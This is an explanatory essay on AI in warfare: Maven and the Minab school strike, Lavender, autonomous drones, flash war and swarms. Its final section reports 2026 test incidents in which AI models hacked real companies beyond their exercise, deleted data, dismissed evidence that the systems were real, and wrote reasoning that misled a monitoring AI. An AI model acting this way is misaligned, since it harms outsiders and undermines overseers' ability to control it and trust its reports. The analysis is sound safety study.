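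The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It thought the Americans had known there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission did not have the Pentagon's files.

The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war. According to Egypt Independent (2026), members of Congress said the general submitted a first version in April and that CENTCOM then held on to it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November elections. In late October there was still no release date.

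### From a database entry to a missile

American forces plan strikes on fixed sites in a series of steps, roughly as follows:

1. Analysts keep a record of each site, with its coordinates and its function.
2. Planners choose sites whose destruction would serve the commander's aims.
3. Intelligence staff vet each site by checking that the information about it is accurate.
4. Planners and lawyers check that the law of war and the commander's own rules allow the attack, and that the site is not on a no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals.
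5. Specialists choose a weapon and an aim point and estimate the harm to civilians.
6. A commander approves the strike.
7. A crew loads the coordinates and fires.

A wrong entry at the first step can pass most later steps without anyone making another mistake. A lawyer who asks whether an IRGC building is a lawful target will normally conclude that it is. Analysts estimating civilian harm can assess the nearby houses carefully and still treat the people inside the target as military personnel. The Tomahawk then flies accurately to its assigned coordinates. Only vetting and the no-strike list are likely to catch the error, and the list works only if someone has put the school on it.

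Maven is used in several of these steps. It combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports, and uses image recognition to find objects such as vehicles. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said Maven helped identify top-priority targets in Iran and choose weapons for them. According to EconoTimes' summary of the Bloomberg investigation, Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day, and it cut the time needed to draw up proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

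The same summary reports that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. The military could therefore produce target lists faster, but had lost some of the people whose job was to question them.

### How speed affects review

A small example with invented numbers shows why this combination is dangerous. Suppose that 1 percent of the records in a target database are out of date, and that ten reviewers each work ten hours a day. At 50 targets a day they can spend two hours on each, and at 1,000 targets a day they can spend six minutes. Suppose also that a two-hour review misses 20 percent of the out-of-date records and a six-minute review misses 80 percent. Then

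wrong strikes per day = targets per day × share of records out of date × share that review misses.

| | 50 targets, 10 reviewers | 1,000 targets, 10 reviewers | 1,000 targets, 200 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time per target | 2 hours | 6 minutes | 2 hours |
| Out-of-date records per day | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Share that review misses | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong strikes per day | 0.1 | 8 | 2 |
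| Wrong strikes per 1,000 targets | 2 | 8 | 2 |

Hitting 20 times as many targets a day leads to 80 times as many wrong strikes a day. Some of that increase comes simply from hitting more targets, so the last row compares the wrong strikes over the same 1,000 targets, which the slower force would need 20 days to hit. Hitting them all in one day still causes four times as many wrong strikes, because reviewers have less time to catch the same rate of database errors.

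The slower force can also learn from its mistakes. At 50 targets a day, the first wrong strike would come after about ten days on average, and planners could then stop and recheck the remaining sites. At 1,000 a day, all eight wrong strikes would probably happen before anyone had investigated the first.

Planners had been developing targets in Iran for years, so unlike in the example, they did not have to review all of them in a day. However, Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that hundreds of sites were added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, each with a large file of intelligence. O'Connor gives a total of 13,000 targets after a month, or about 430 a day. Nobody has published an audit of the other strikes, so one known school among 1,000 targets is weak evidence of the true error rate.

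Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, reviewers may have lacked time to check targets whose destruction had little strategic value.

### How much AI contributed

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was probably not to blame and that the strike looked like ordinary human error. Six months later, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the site and that some CENTCOM staff had trusted its recommendations too much. These accounts are largely compatible. People failed to update the record, Maven passed on the outdated record, and other people may have accepted the recommendation because it came from Maven. That would be automation bias,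 though there is no public account of what the reviewers saw or how long they had.

The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is even less clear. The New York Times reported that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot had apparently played no decisive part. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to choose targets in Iran. If a supplier cannot find out how its software was used, it can learn little from the accident.

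Nobody has publicly named the person who approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CENTCOM commander, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment. EconoTimes notes that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. These accounts treat Maven as a decision-support system, unlike weapons that choose targets themselves.

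An earlier American mistake shows that such an error does not require AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. The CIA's director testified that this was the only target the CIA had proposed in the campaign, so the volume of targets was not the problem. China never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

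The United States might therefore have bombed the Minab school even without Maven. A slower process might have left the building off the first day's list or given someone time to look at a recent photograph, but we can't be sure of that from the public evidence. AI probably made a familiar kind of mistake more likely to go uncaught, which is a weaker claim than that AI chose to bomb a school.

Nothing in these reports suggests that Maven was misaligned in the sense of having learned an aim of its own. It proposed targets because the military wanted them. The case resembles problems with more advanced AI in how the system was supervised. When any system works much faster than its supervisors, they can end up approving results they have not understood, whether those results are targets or software. But CENTCOM could have stopped using Maven at any time, and nothing suggests that Maven could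 have resisted.

### Lavender in Gaza

Israel's Lavender system is a more direct example of people approving a machine's choices with little checking. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had analysed surveillance data on people in Gaza and marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, whom the army could then bomb. Keating cites the magazine's finding that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp", despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

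One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could approve 180 targets in an hour. If the system was wrong about a tenth of the 37,000 people on its list, it marked about 3,700 by mistake, though +972 did not say that the army attacked everyone on the list.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It said the system was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts might describe the same system, since officers could complete the required examination in 20 seconds.

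The Minab record was wrong about one building, and apparently nobody who approved the strike knew. With Lavender, according to the officers, the army had checked a sample of the results, found the error rate and used the system anyway. That makes the resulting deaths harder to call accidents. It also means a more accurate display or a better-trained reviewer would not have solved the problem, because commanders had decided how many errors they would accept.

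### Maven in Syria and Somalia

Maven is older than the Iran war. The Pentagon began the project with Google, which withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. In *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation published with The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) looks for effects on civilians in the project's early years, drawing on *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

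During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men in the vehicle died. The third, who lost an arm, said that his friends had been driving him home after work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal error was the judgement that it was hostile. Better detection can increase the number of such judgements people must make quickly.

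Shabibi looks at Somalia around December 2017, when Maven reached the air base used by American special forces at Baledogle. The investigation reports more civilian harm after Maven's introduction and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. But the number of American strikes that used Maven's algorithms is secret, so outsiders cannot properly compare strikes made with and without the software.

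The study can only compare periods, and other things changed in Somalia at about the same time. In March 2017 Trump loosened the rules for attacks there, and American strikes rose from 35 in 2017 to 63 in 2019 by the military's count. More strikes under looser rules could have harmed more civilians even if Maven had improved each one. The study is a reasonable answer to the claim that Maven demonstrably protected civilians in Somalia, but it cannot show that Maven caused the increase in civilian harm.

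### The case for AI checks and the changes after Minab

In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States argued that AI could help protect civilians because software could process more information than people can, and so give commanders a better idea of where civilians are and what a weapon would do to them. Minab gives this argument some support. The playground had been visible from above for years, and a program that compared new satellite images with old records might have flagged the building before the war.

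Critics sometimes cite 2024 Pentagon data, reported by Air Force Times, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy was below 30 percent. These figures are old for AI, and they measure how well the software recognises objects in images, so they have little bearing on Minab, where the reported error was already in the database.

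In response to the strike, CENTCOM tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Keating reports that Palantir upgraded Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before recommending a target.

Whether this helps will depend on what the software checks. Software that checks a new photograph could catch a mistake like the one at Minab, but software that only rechecks the old record would be as useless as the matching screens in the 1979 nuclear false alarm, and its approval could make reviewers more confident in a wrong target. In the worked example, at 1,000 targets a day, software that removed nine out of ten stale records would cut wrong strikes from 8 a day to 0.8. That is still eight times the daily figure for the slower force, and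 commanders might use the time saved to attack more targets.

The opinion article *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Like the 2003 order that stopped Patriot batteries from firing without permission, such a pause could begin before anyone understood the fault. However, Iran could use the pause to move its forces. Commanders might reduce that risk by pausing only the strikes that relied on similarly old records, if they could identify those strikes.

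## Drones that choose their own targets

Software helped draw up the target list that included the Minab school, but a person apparently approved the strike. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone with no pilot and no radio link flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and killed three people. Ukrainian investigators believe its operators chose the petrol station and left the software to choose what to hit there. If they are right, the drone was an autonomous weapon, and nobody could have called it back after launch.

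### What investigators found in Zaporizhzhia

Most of the details come from a New York Times report of 24 August, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). The drone was a Molniya, which looks like a model aeroplane. Investigators who examined wreckage from this and other attacks in the city found cameras but no antennas. They also found the Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and sells for a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but told the newspaper that resellers offer it widely.

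The data on the computer was not encrypted, so Ukrainian officials could read it. From what they found, they think an attack works like this:

1. Operators load images of the terrain and set a particular petrol station as the destination.
2. The drone compares the view from its camera with those images to stay on course.
3. Near the station, its software looks for objects it has learned to recognise, most likely propane tanks, and steers towards one.

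In most earlier drones with AI, a pilot picked the target and the software only kept the drone pointed at it for the last part of the flight. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* dates machine vision on Russia's Lancet-3 drone to the second half of 2023, and Ukraine's first demonstrations to March 2024. A drone that needs no pilot can fly without a radio link that the enemy could jam, but without that link its own side cannot stop it.

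On 6 July the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and never reached a propane tank, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The deaths seem to have come from bad navigation, and nothing suggests that the software mistook people for tanks. A simpler drone flying to fixed coordinates might have hit the same wall. The people who sent an explosive drone there endangered civilians whatever it hit. The legal scholar Luke Moffett argues in *Faster, not wiser* (2026) that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime.

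Accounts of the attack differ. On the day of the attack, the regional governor reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, and said the drone had hit the station's grounds (prm.ua, *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*). Later reports give three dead and say the drone crashed into a wall. The New York Times calls the system experimental, but three days earlier a Ukrainian news site had already reported mass use of autonomous Molniyas in the city (Kostenko (2026), *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*).

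It is also uncertain how much investigators recovered from the drone that killed the three people. The newspaper's reporters photographed computers from two other drones, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of their article, notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. That drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. This is good evidence that nobody was steering it, but weaker evidence that its software was choosing a target, because a drone with preset coordinates would also have been silent. For evidence about the targeting, the public has to rely on Ukrainian officials' account of the code.

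### Earlier candidates for the first such killing

Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The New York Times that the attack would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Moffett makes the broader claim that it was the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians. This is wrong under the broad definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes landmines, because mines have killed civilians for generations. The claim is more plausible if limited to weapons that recognise targets from camera images, though even then the record before 2026 is unclear.

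The best-known earlier candidate is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya wrote that forces allied to the Tripoli government had used such weapons in 2020 against the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar. The panel said the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone in that mode, and it published no recovered software or flight record, but many newspapers took the report to mean that a robot had killed someone on its own for the first time. The head of the manufacturer, STM, said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. The panel's report shows that the weapon was probably in Libya, but does not establish what it did there.

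A clearer claim comes from one named source, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He says that around mid-2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers in what he called "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially does not use such weapons. However, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has since said that Ukraine is testing self-targeting drones in Crimea. If Kokhanovskyy is right, his test came two years before Zaporizhzhia, though its victims were soldiers.

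People sometimes cite an even older accident, from an exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa in October 2007. A computer-controlled anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers. Early reports suggested a software fault, but the military's inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. If the inquiry was right, no software chose the soldiers as targets, and this was an ordinary gun accident. Even a software fault might only have moved the barrel, without selecting a target. Whatever the cause, the accident shows how little time people may have to stop an automatic weapon when it malfunctions.

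Zaporizhzhia is therefore better documented than any of these cases, but it may well not have been the first.

### How much damage before someone can stop it

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, offers a way to compare such weapons regardless of which came first. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), he argues that the danger depends on how likely a weapon is to fail and how much damage it can do before people regain control or it stops by itself. He calls the second factor "damage potential", which depends on the warhead, surroundings, speed of attack, ammunition, range, and how quickly anyone can intervene.

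Scharre uses "loss of control" for any failure of a system to behave as its operator intended. By this definition, the crash in Zaporizhzhia was a loss of control, even though the drone destroyed itself at once. The crash would not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

To isolate the effect of autonomy, Scharre imagines four weapons that hunt enemy radars with the same sensor and recognition software. Two of them exist, and two were hypothetical when he wrote.

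| Weapon | Who approves each target | How long it can search | Wrong targets it could hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | The operator, by launching at a known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes in flight | One |
| Harpy, a loitering munition | Nobody, after launch | More than 2.5 hours | One, possibly far from where anyone expected |
| Drone that asks permission | The operator, each time | Many hours | One or a few before the operator stops approving |
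| Drone that does not ask | Nobody, after launch | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

If the software mistook civilian radars for enemy ones, it would make the same mistake in all four weapons, but the last could repeat it until it ran out of missiles. Scharre thinks such a drone would be especially dangerous in a crisis. A commander might send one to patrol a border before any fighting, and it could start a war by attacking a radar that would be a legitimate target in wartime.

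A weapon that fails less often can still be more dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone with 12 missiles can attack every two minutes, and a supervisor needs four minutes to notice a fault and stop it. After a fault, the drone makes about two wrong attacks with a supervisor and could make 12 without one. If the supervised drone fails on 3 percent of missions and the unsupervised one on 1 percent, the supervised drone averages 0.06 wrong attacks per mission and the unsupervised one could average 0.12, twice as many.

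The Molniya in Zaporizhzhia most resembles the Harpy, since it carried one warhead and could not return. Its damage potential was small by Scharre's measure, but three people died. Much greater harm would require many weapons to fail at the same time.

### A thousand drones with the same flaw

Copies of a program share its faults, so a single flaw can make many units fail at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Engineers knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software. The pilots were nearly lost, but nobody died.

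Compare two fleets of 1,000 drones. In the first, each drone has its own independent 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong target. In the second, all the drones share a flaw, and there is a 1 percent chance that conditions on the day will trigger it in every one of them. The average number of wrong attacks is the same:

independent errors: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10

shared flaw: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

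But the outcomes around that average are very different.

| | Independent errors | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong attacks per battle | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 99.5 |
| Chance of none | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance of more than 20 | About 0.15% | 1% |
| Chance of all 1,000 | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 1% |

The first army's drones make about ten wrong attacks in nearly every battle, so its commanders know what to expect and can decide whether to accept it. The second army's drones usually make none. Even after 50 full-scale trials, there would be a 61 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) that the second army had seen no failure, and it might reasonably conclude that the drones were safe. Over 100 battles, however, the chance of at least one mass failure is 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

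Real fleets would fall between these extremes, because drones in different places see different things. A flaw triggered by low sun, for example, might affect only those flying west in the evening. But an enemy can search for the trigger on purpose, and then the 1 percent is no longer a good guide to how often the drones will fail. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment in which image-recognition networks labelled patterns that looked like static or wavy lines as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. An enemy who found a pattern like that could paint it on a roof, and every drone running the same network might respond the same way.

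Testing can't easily rule this out. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that engineers could not formally prove how a learned system would behave and could only observe it in a range of situations. An army can test many of the conditions it expects, but its enemy will try to create conditions it doesn't expect.

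Scharre thinks thousands of people, by contrast, are very unlikely to all make precisely the same mistake. He is mostly right, though shared training, like that of the Patriot crews, can make people's errors more alike. Still, the captains of the Sides and the Vincennes reached opposite conclusions from nearly the same data, which two copies of one program would not normally do.

The F-22 episode shows that common-cause failure happens in military software. There is no public record of a whole fleet of armed drones attacking the wrong targets. The six or so drones in Zaporizhzhia presumably ran similar software, but nobody has said whether the others made the same navigation error.

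### Flash war

A large accident could also happen without a flaw in either side's weapons. Suppose two countries have automated drones patrolling a disputed border, each programmed to shoot back. One drone turns sharply to avoid a bird, and a drone on the other side classifies the turn as an attack and fires. The first country's drones return fire, as programmed, and within minutes the two forces are fighting a battle that no commander ordered. Scharre and others call this a "flash war", after the stock market's flash crash of 2010.

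Whether such an exchange dies out depends on how strongly each side reacts. Let r be the average number of new attacks that each attack provokes. If r is below 1, one mistaken attack leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

attacks. With r = 0.5 that is only two, and with r = 0.9 it is ten. If r is 1.5, the exchange grows, and after ten rounds there have been 171 attacks. People normally bring r down by asking what happened and ordering their forces to hold fire. If each round takes a day, they have ten days to do so. If each takes a minute, they have ten minutes, and may spend most of them finding out that anything is wrong. So speed is dangerous mainly because it removes the chance to change the reaction.

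War lacks a safeguard that markets have. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, and Scharre reports that these automatic halts took effect more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. War has no exchange to halt it, and neither side would show the other its software beforehand. But an army can still program its own drones to stop after a few shots and wait for orders, which would lower r without the enemy's agreement. The army would have to accept some losses if the attack turned out to be real. *Small Wars Journal* predicts pressure against such pauses, because a country facing fast swarms will want equally fast defences.

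Flash war remains a conjecture. Russia and Ukraine use enormous numbers of drones against each other, but people have piloted most of them, and the two countries were already at war, so this war is little evidence of whether automated forces could start one. In 2003, Patriot radars probably created false missiles by interfering with each other, which is a small example of unexpected interaction, though between batteries on the same side. A flash war would also have to spread to nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe on the scale that the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 could have, and under present policies people would decide whether to use those weapons.

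### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

A third worry is that the weapons might work as intended. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who took part in the 2010s debate over long-term risk, has argued that autonomous weapons are more scalable than rifles, because a few people could launch a million drones that find their own victims, while firing a million rifles takes a million soldiers. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, has argued that large, armed, fully autonomous drone swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction because they can do great harm and are poor at telling civilians from soldiers.

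Strictly speaking, a swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with each other. The swarms armies have used so far are small. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) describes three Ukrainian drones that decided among themselves when and how to attack. Kokhanovskyy's unconfirmed test involved ten drones. The drones over Zaporizhzhia flew together but sent no radio signals, so they may not have been coordinating.

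If, for illustration, one drone in five got past defences and breakdowns and killed one person, killing 100,000 people would take 500,000 drones. That is a huge number to launch at once, but Ukraine already makes millions of drones a year, and a computer able to recognise a target costs a few hundred dollars. A determined state could therefore conceivably carry out an attack on the scale of Hiroshima. Killing roughly a tenth of humanity, Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophe, would take about four billion drones on the same assumption. Swarms could plausibly be weapons of mass destruction without being an existential risk on their own.

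### Range, ammunition and precision

The most obvious reply to all these fears is that drones get used up. A Harpy has one warhead and fuel for a few hours, and the Molniya that hit the wall could do no more harm afterwards. No drone in these cases could refuel itself or build another, so people would have to keep supplying a campaign that lasted weeks, and they could stop. This is a strong reply to the idea that an autonomous weapon might escape and threaten humanity, but a weaker one to flash war and mass attack, which might be over within hours. The reply also assumes that a weapon without orders is harmless until its fuel runs out. Scharre credits John Borrie, a disarmament researcher, with pointing out that a malfunctioning weapon that ignores commands could act as an accidental minefield, keeping everyone away even if it never fired.

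The other reply is that better software might save lives. Kramer reports that some experts want to require future weapons to carry AI, because an artillery shell cannot identify what it is about to hit. Scharre recounts an incident from the Kosovo war that supports part of this argument. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E launched a camera-guided weapon at coordinates where they expected a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough for them to make out what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field.

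An unguided bomb would have hit the church. An autonomous weapon might have avoided it if its makers had trained it to recognise churches, or to abort its attack when it could not find a radar. The officer spared the church without needing an instruction about that particular building. Scharre prefers a design that combines programmed checks with human judgement. In an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells over bases, the software marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft so that the guns will not fire there, and a person then confirms each target.

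Precision helps civilians only if the people who set the targets want to spare them. Ukrainian air-defence officials say that Russia has been aiming its autonomous drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks. The Molniya that hit a wall on 6 July would have flown on towards the tanks if it had been more accurate.

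## AI models that entered real computer systems during tests in 2026

In 2026, when several AI models could not finish a hacking exercise, they searched for other ways to finish it and broke into the computers of real companies. The drone that hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia could not search for another petrol station in this way. The models were general-purpose language models rather than weapons, and they injured nobody. But they carried on with a task past the limits their makers intended, which is one of the main worries behind arguments about existential risk.

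### Exercises with an open connection

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack to learn what safeguards it needs. In a common type of test, "capture the flag", the model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. The practice network should have no route to the internet.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and on 30 July reported three break-ins by its Claude models in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 9 September Anthropic added a fourth break-in, from January, that the first search had missed, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity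 incidents*.

All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and neither company knew. The instructions also did not say which systems were off limits. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in the public versions. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

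| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning described the target | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, then used a login leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it | A simulation | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target; copied user data and deleted records | A real company taking part in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
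| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its practice machine shut down | A sealed copy of the internet, until near the end | The model identified a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its own target, tried to give up, then broke into an outsider's system | Part of the exercise | The run used up its budget |

Other developers had similar incidents with the same testing company. Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw at another company (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, CNN). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, in one case by guessing passwords (*Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). A Google vice-president said that Gemini stopped each time once it detected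 that it had reached a real company. It reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

### Why the models kept going

The misconfiguration explains how the models got onto the internet, but it doesn't explain as well why they continued as signs accumulated that the systems were real. In July Anthropic said the models had believed the systems were simulated. By September Anthropic had withdrawn this explanation because it relied on what the models had written about their own beliefs. Its researchers had since replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence to see what would change the models' behaviour.

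Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the year on the computers was 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. When security scanners installed the package, it described the scanners as scripted actors. The researchers later showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so in about 1 percent of its actions.

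Stronger evidence that the systems were real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. The researchers added such evidence and replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the malicious package. It acknowledged that the systems might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45 percent, the same as before. It gave up the planned upload only when shown an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 percent of replays.

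A reminder to touch only the named systems made Mythos 5 stop in 90 percent of replays when given immediately before the next action, but in 40 percent when the model had taken three more steps since. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect".

Opus 4.7, by contrast, described the company as real but assumed that it had permission to attack. In replays, proof that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's system from about 69 to 23 percent, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. So it failed mostly because it never checked whether it had permission.

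The internal research model checked at length whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was not. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped, which in July looked like the most encouraging result of the investigation. But when the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰) and within 500 actions about 94 percent of the time. If the model tends to make the same choice each time, as drones with a shared flaw would, a run that did not stop early might never stop. Anthropic does not know which of these two assumptions is closer to the truth.

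The same model behaved much better when its instructions allowed it to end an impossible task without penalty. In every replay, it gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software stopped the command from working.

### Comparison with radar software

In the 2026 incidents, the models treated real systems as a test. NORAD's computers did the reverse in the false alarm of 1979, when they displayed a test as a real attack. Only people could check whether that attack was real, whereas the 2026 models could check for themselves, and the research model did so.

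Patriot malfunctioned, while Claude pursued a task past its intended limits. The Patriot program that misidentified the Tornado had no way to assess whether its criteria suited a sky full of allied aircraft, beyond the checks its engineers had built in. Patriot also did nothing more after it missed the Scud at Dhahran, whereas Claude looked for other targets after it lost its practice target.

The two kinds of failure also need different fixes. An engineer could remove the Dhahran clock error by editing the code. Mythos 5 interpreted the same evidence differently depending on what it had already done, and no single line of code was responsible. Anthropic searched the model's training for a root cause but did not find a definitive one.

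In this respect the models were more like the coordinator on the Vincennes who reported a descent than like the ship's radar. The similarity is only in the pattern of errors, since nobody has shown that stress in a sailor and momentum in a language model work alike. Still, it suggests that better data alone may not correct a model that has already reached a conclusion.

### Concealment and the limits on harm

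Anthropic found no sign that Claude tried to conceal its actions in any of the four incidents. People can correct a system only if they can find out what it has done, and here the records let Anthropic trace the break-ins and notify the victims. If a model had falsified its records or hidden a copy of itself elsewhere, ending the run would not have restored control. Anthropic could have ended any of the four runs, so none was a loss of control under the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It later stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. All four incidents would probably count under the looser definition in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, because the models operated beyond the scope their designers intended.

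The finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because the models did not need to hide. The January break-in went unnoticed until August. By the end of July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations described in its first report, and neither had detected anything.

Anthropic later ran the records through a monitor, a second AI model that looks for sabotage and recklessness. Mythos 5's written reasoning misled the monitor, whether or not anything in Mythos 5 was aimed at doing so. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time when told that no operator would read its answer, compared with 13 percent otherwise. This weakly suggests that its statements depended partly on its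 audience.

Several things kept the harm small. PyPI's own security system removed the package in under an hour, and Anthropic thinks all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies that examine new packages in isolation. Time limits and budgets ended two of the incidents. The models also kept to the assigned exercise, and none tried to copy itself elsewhere.

PyPI's check would also be useful against a more capable model because it did not depend on the model's cooperation. However, such a model might be better at disguising the package. A time limit works as long as the model cannot extend it. The research model's decision to stop is the least reliable of these limits because it seldom recurred.

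### Configuration accident or misaligned behaviour

The incidents can be explained as ordinary accidents in which somebody left a connection open and a model instructed to break into systems broke into real ones. None of the four would have occurred without the open connection. In July, Anthropic itself judged them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had already called the OpenAI breach more a matter of containment than of an attacker, and McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* drew the same lesson from Anthropic's report.

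In its September assessment, Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned, though not a new kind of misalignment. The models were only trying to complete the exercise, but they attacked people nobody had meant them to attack and discounted evidence that should have stopped them. The two readings are compatible, since the incidents required both an unsealed network and a reckless model. They differ on whether to fix the network or the model. Sealing the network protects outsiders during a test, but a model on general release normally has internet access.

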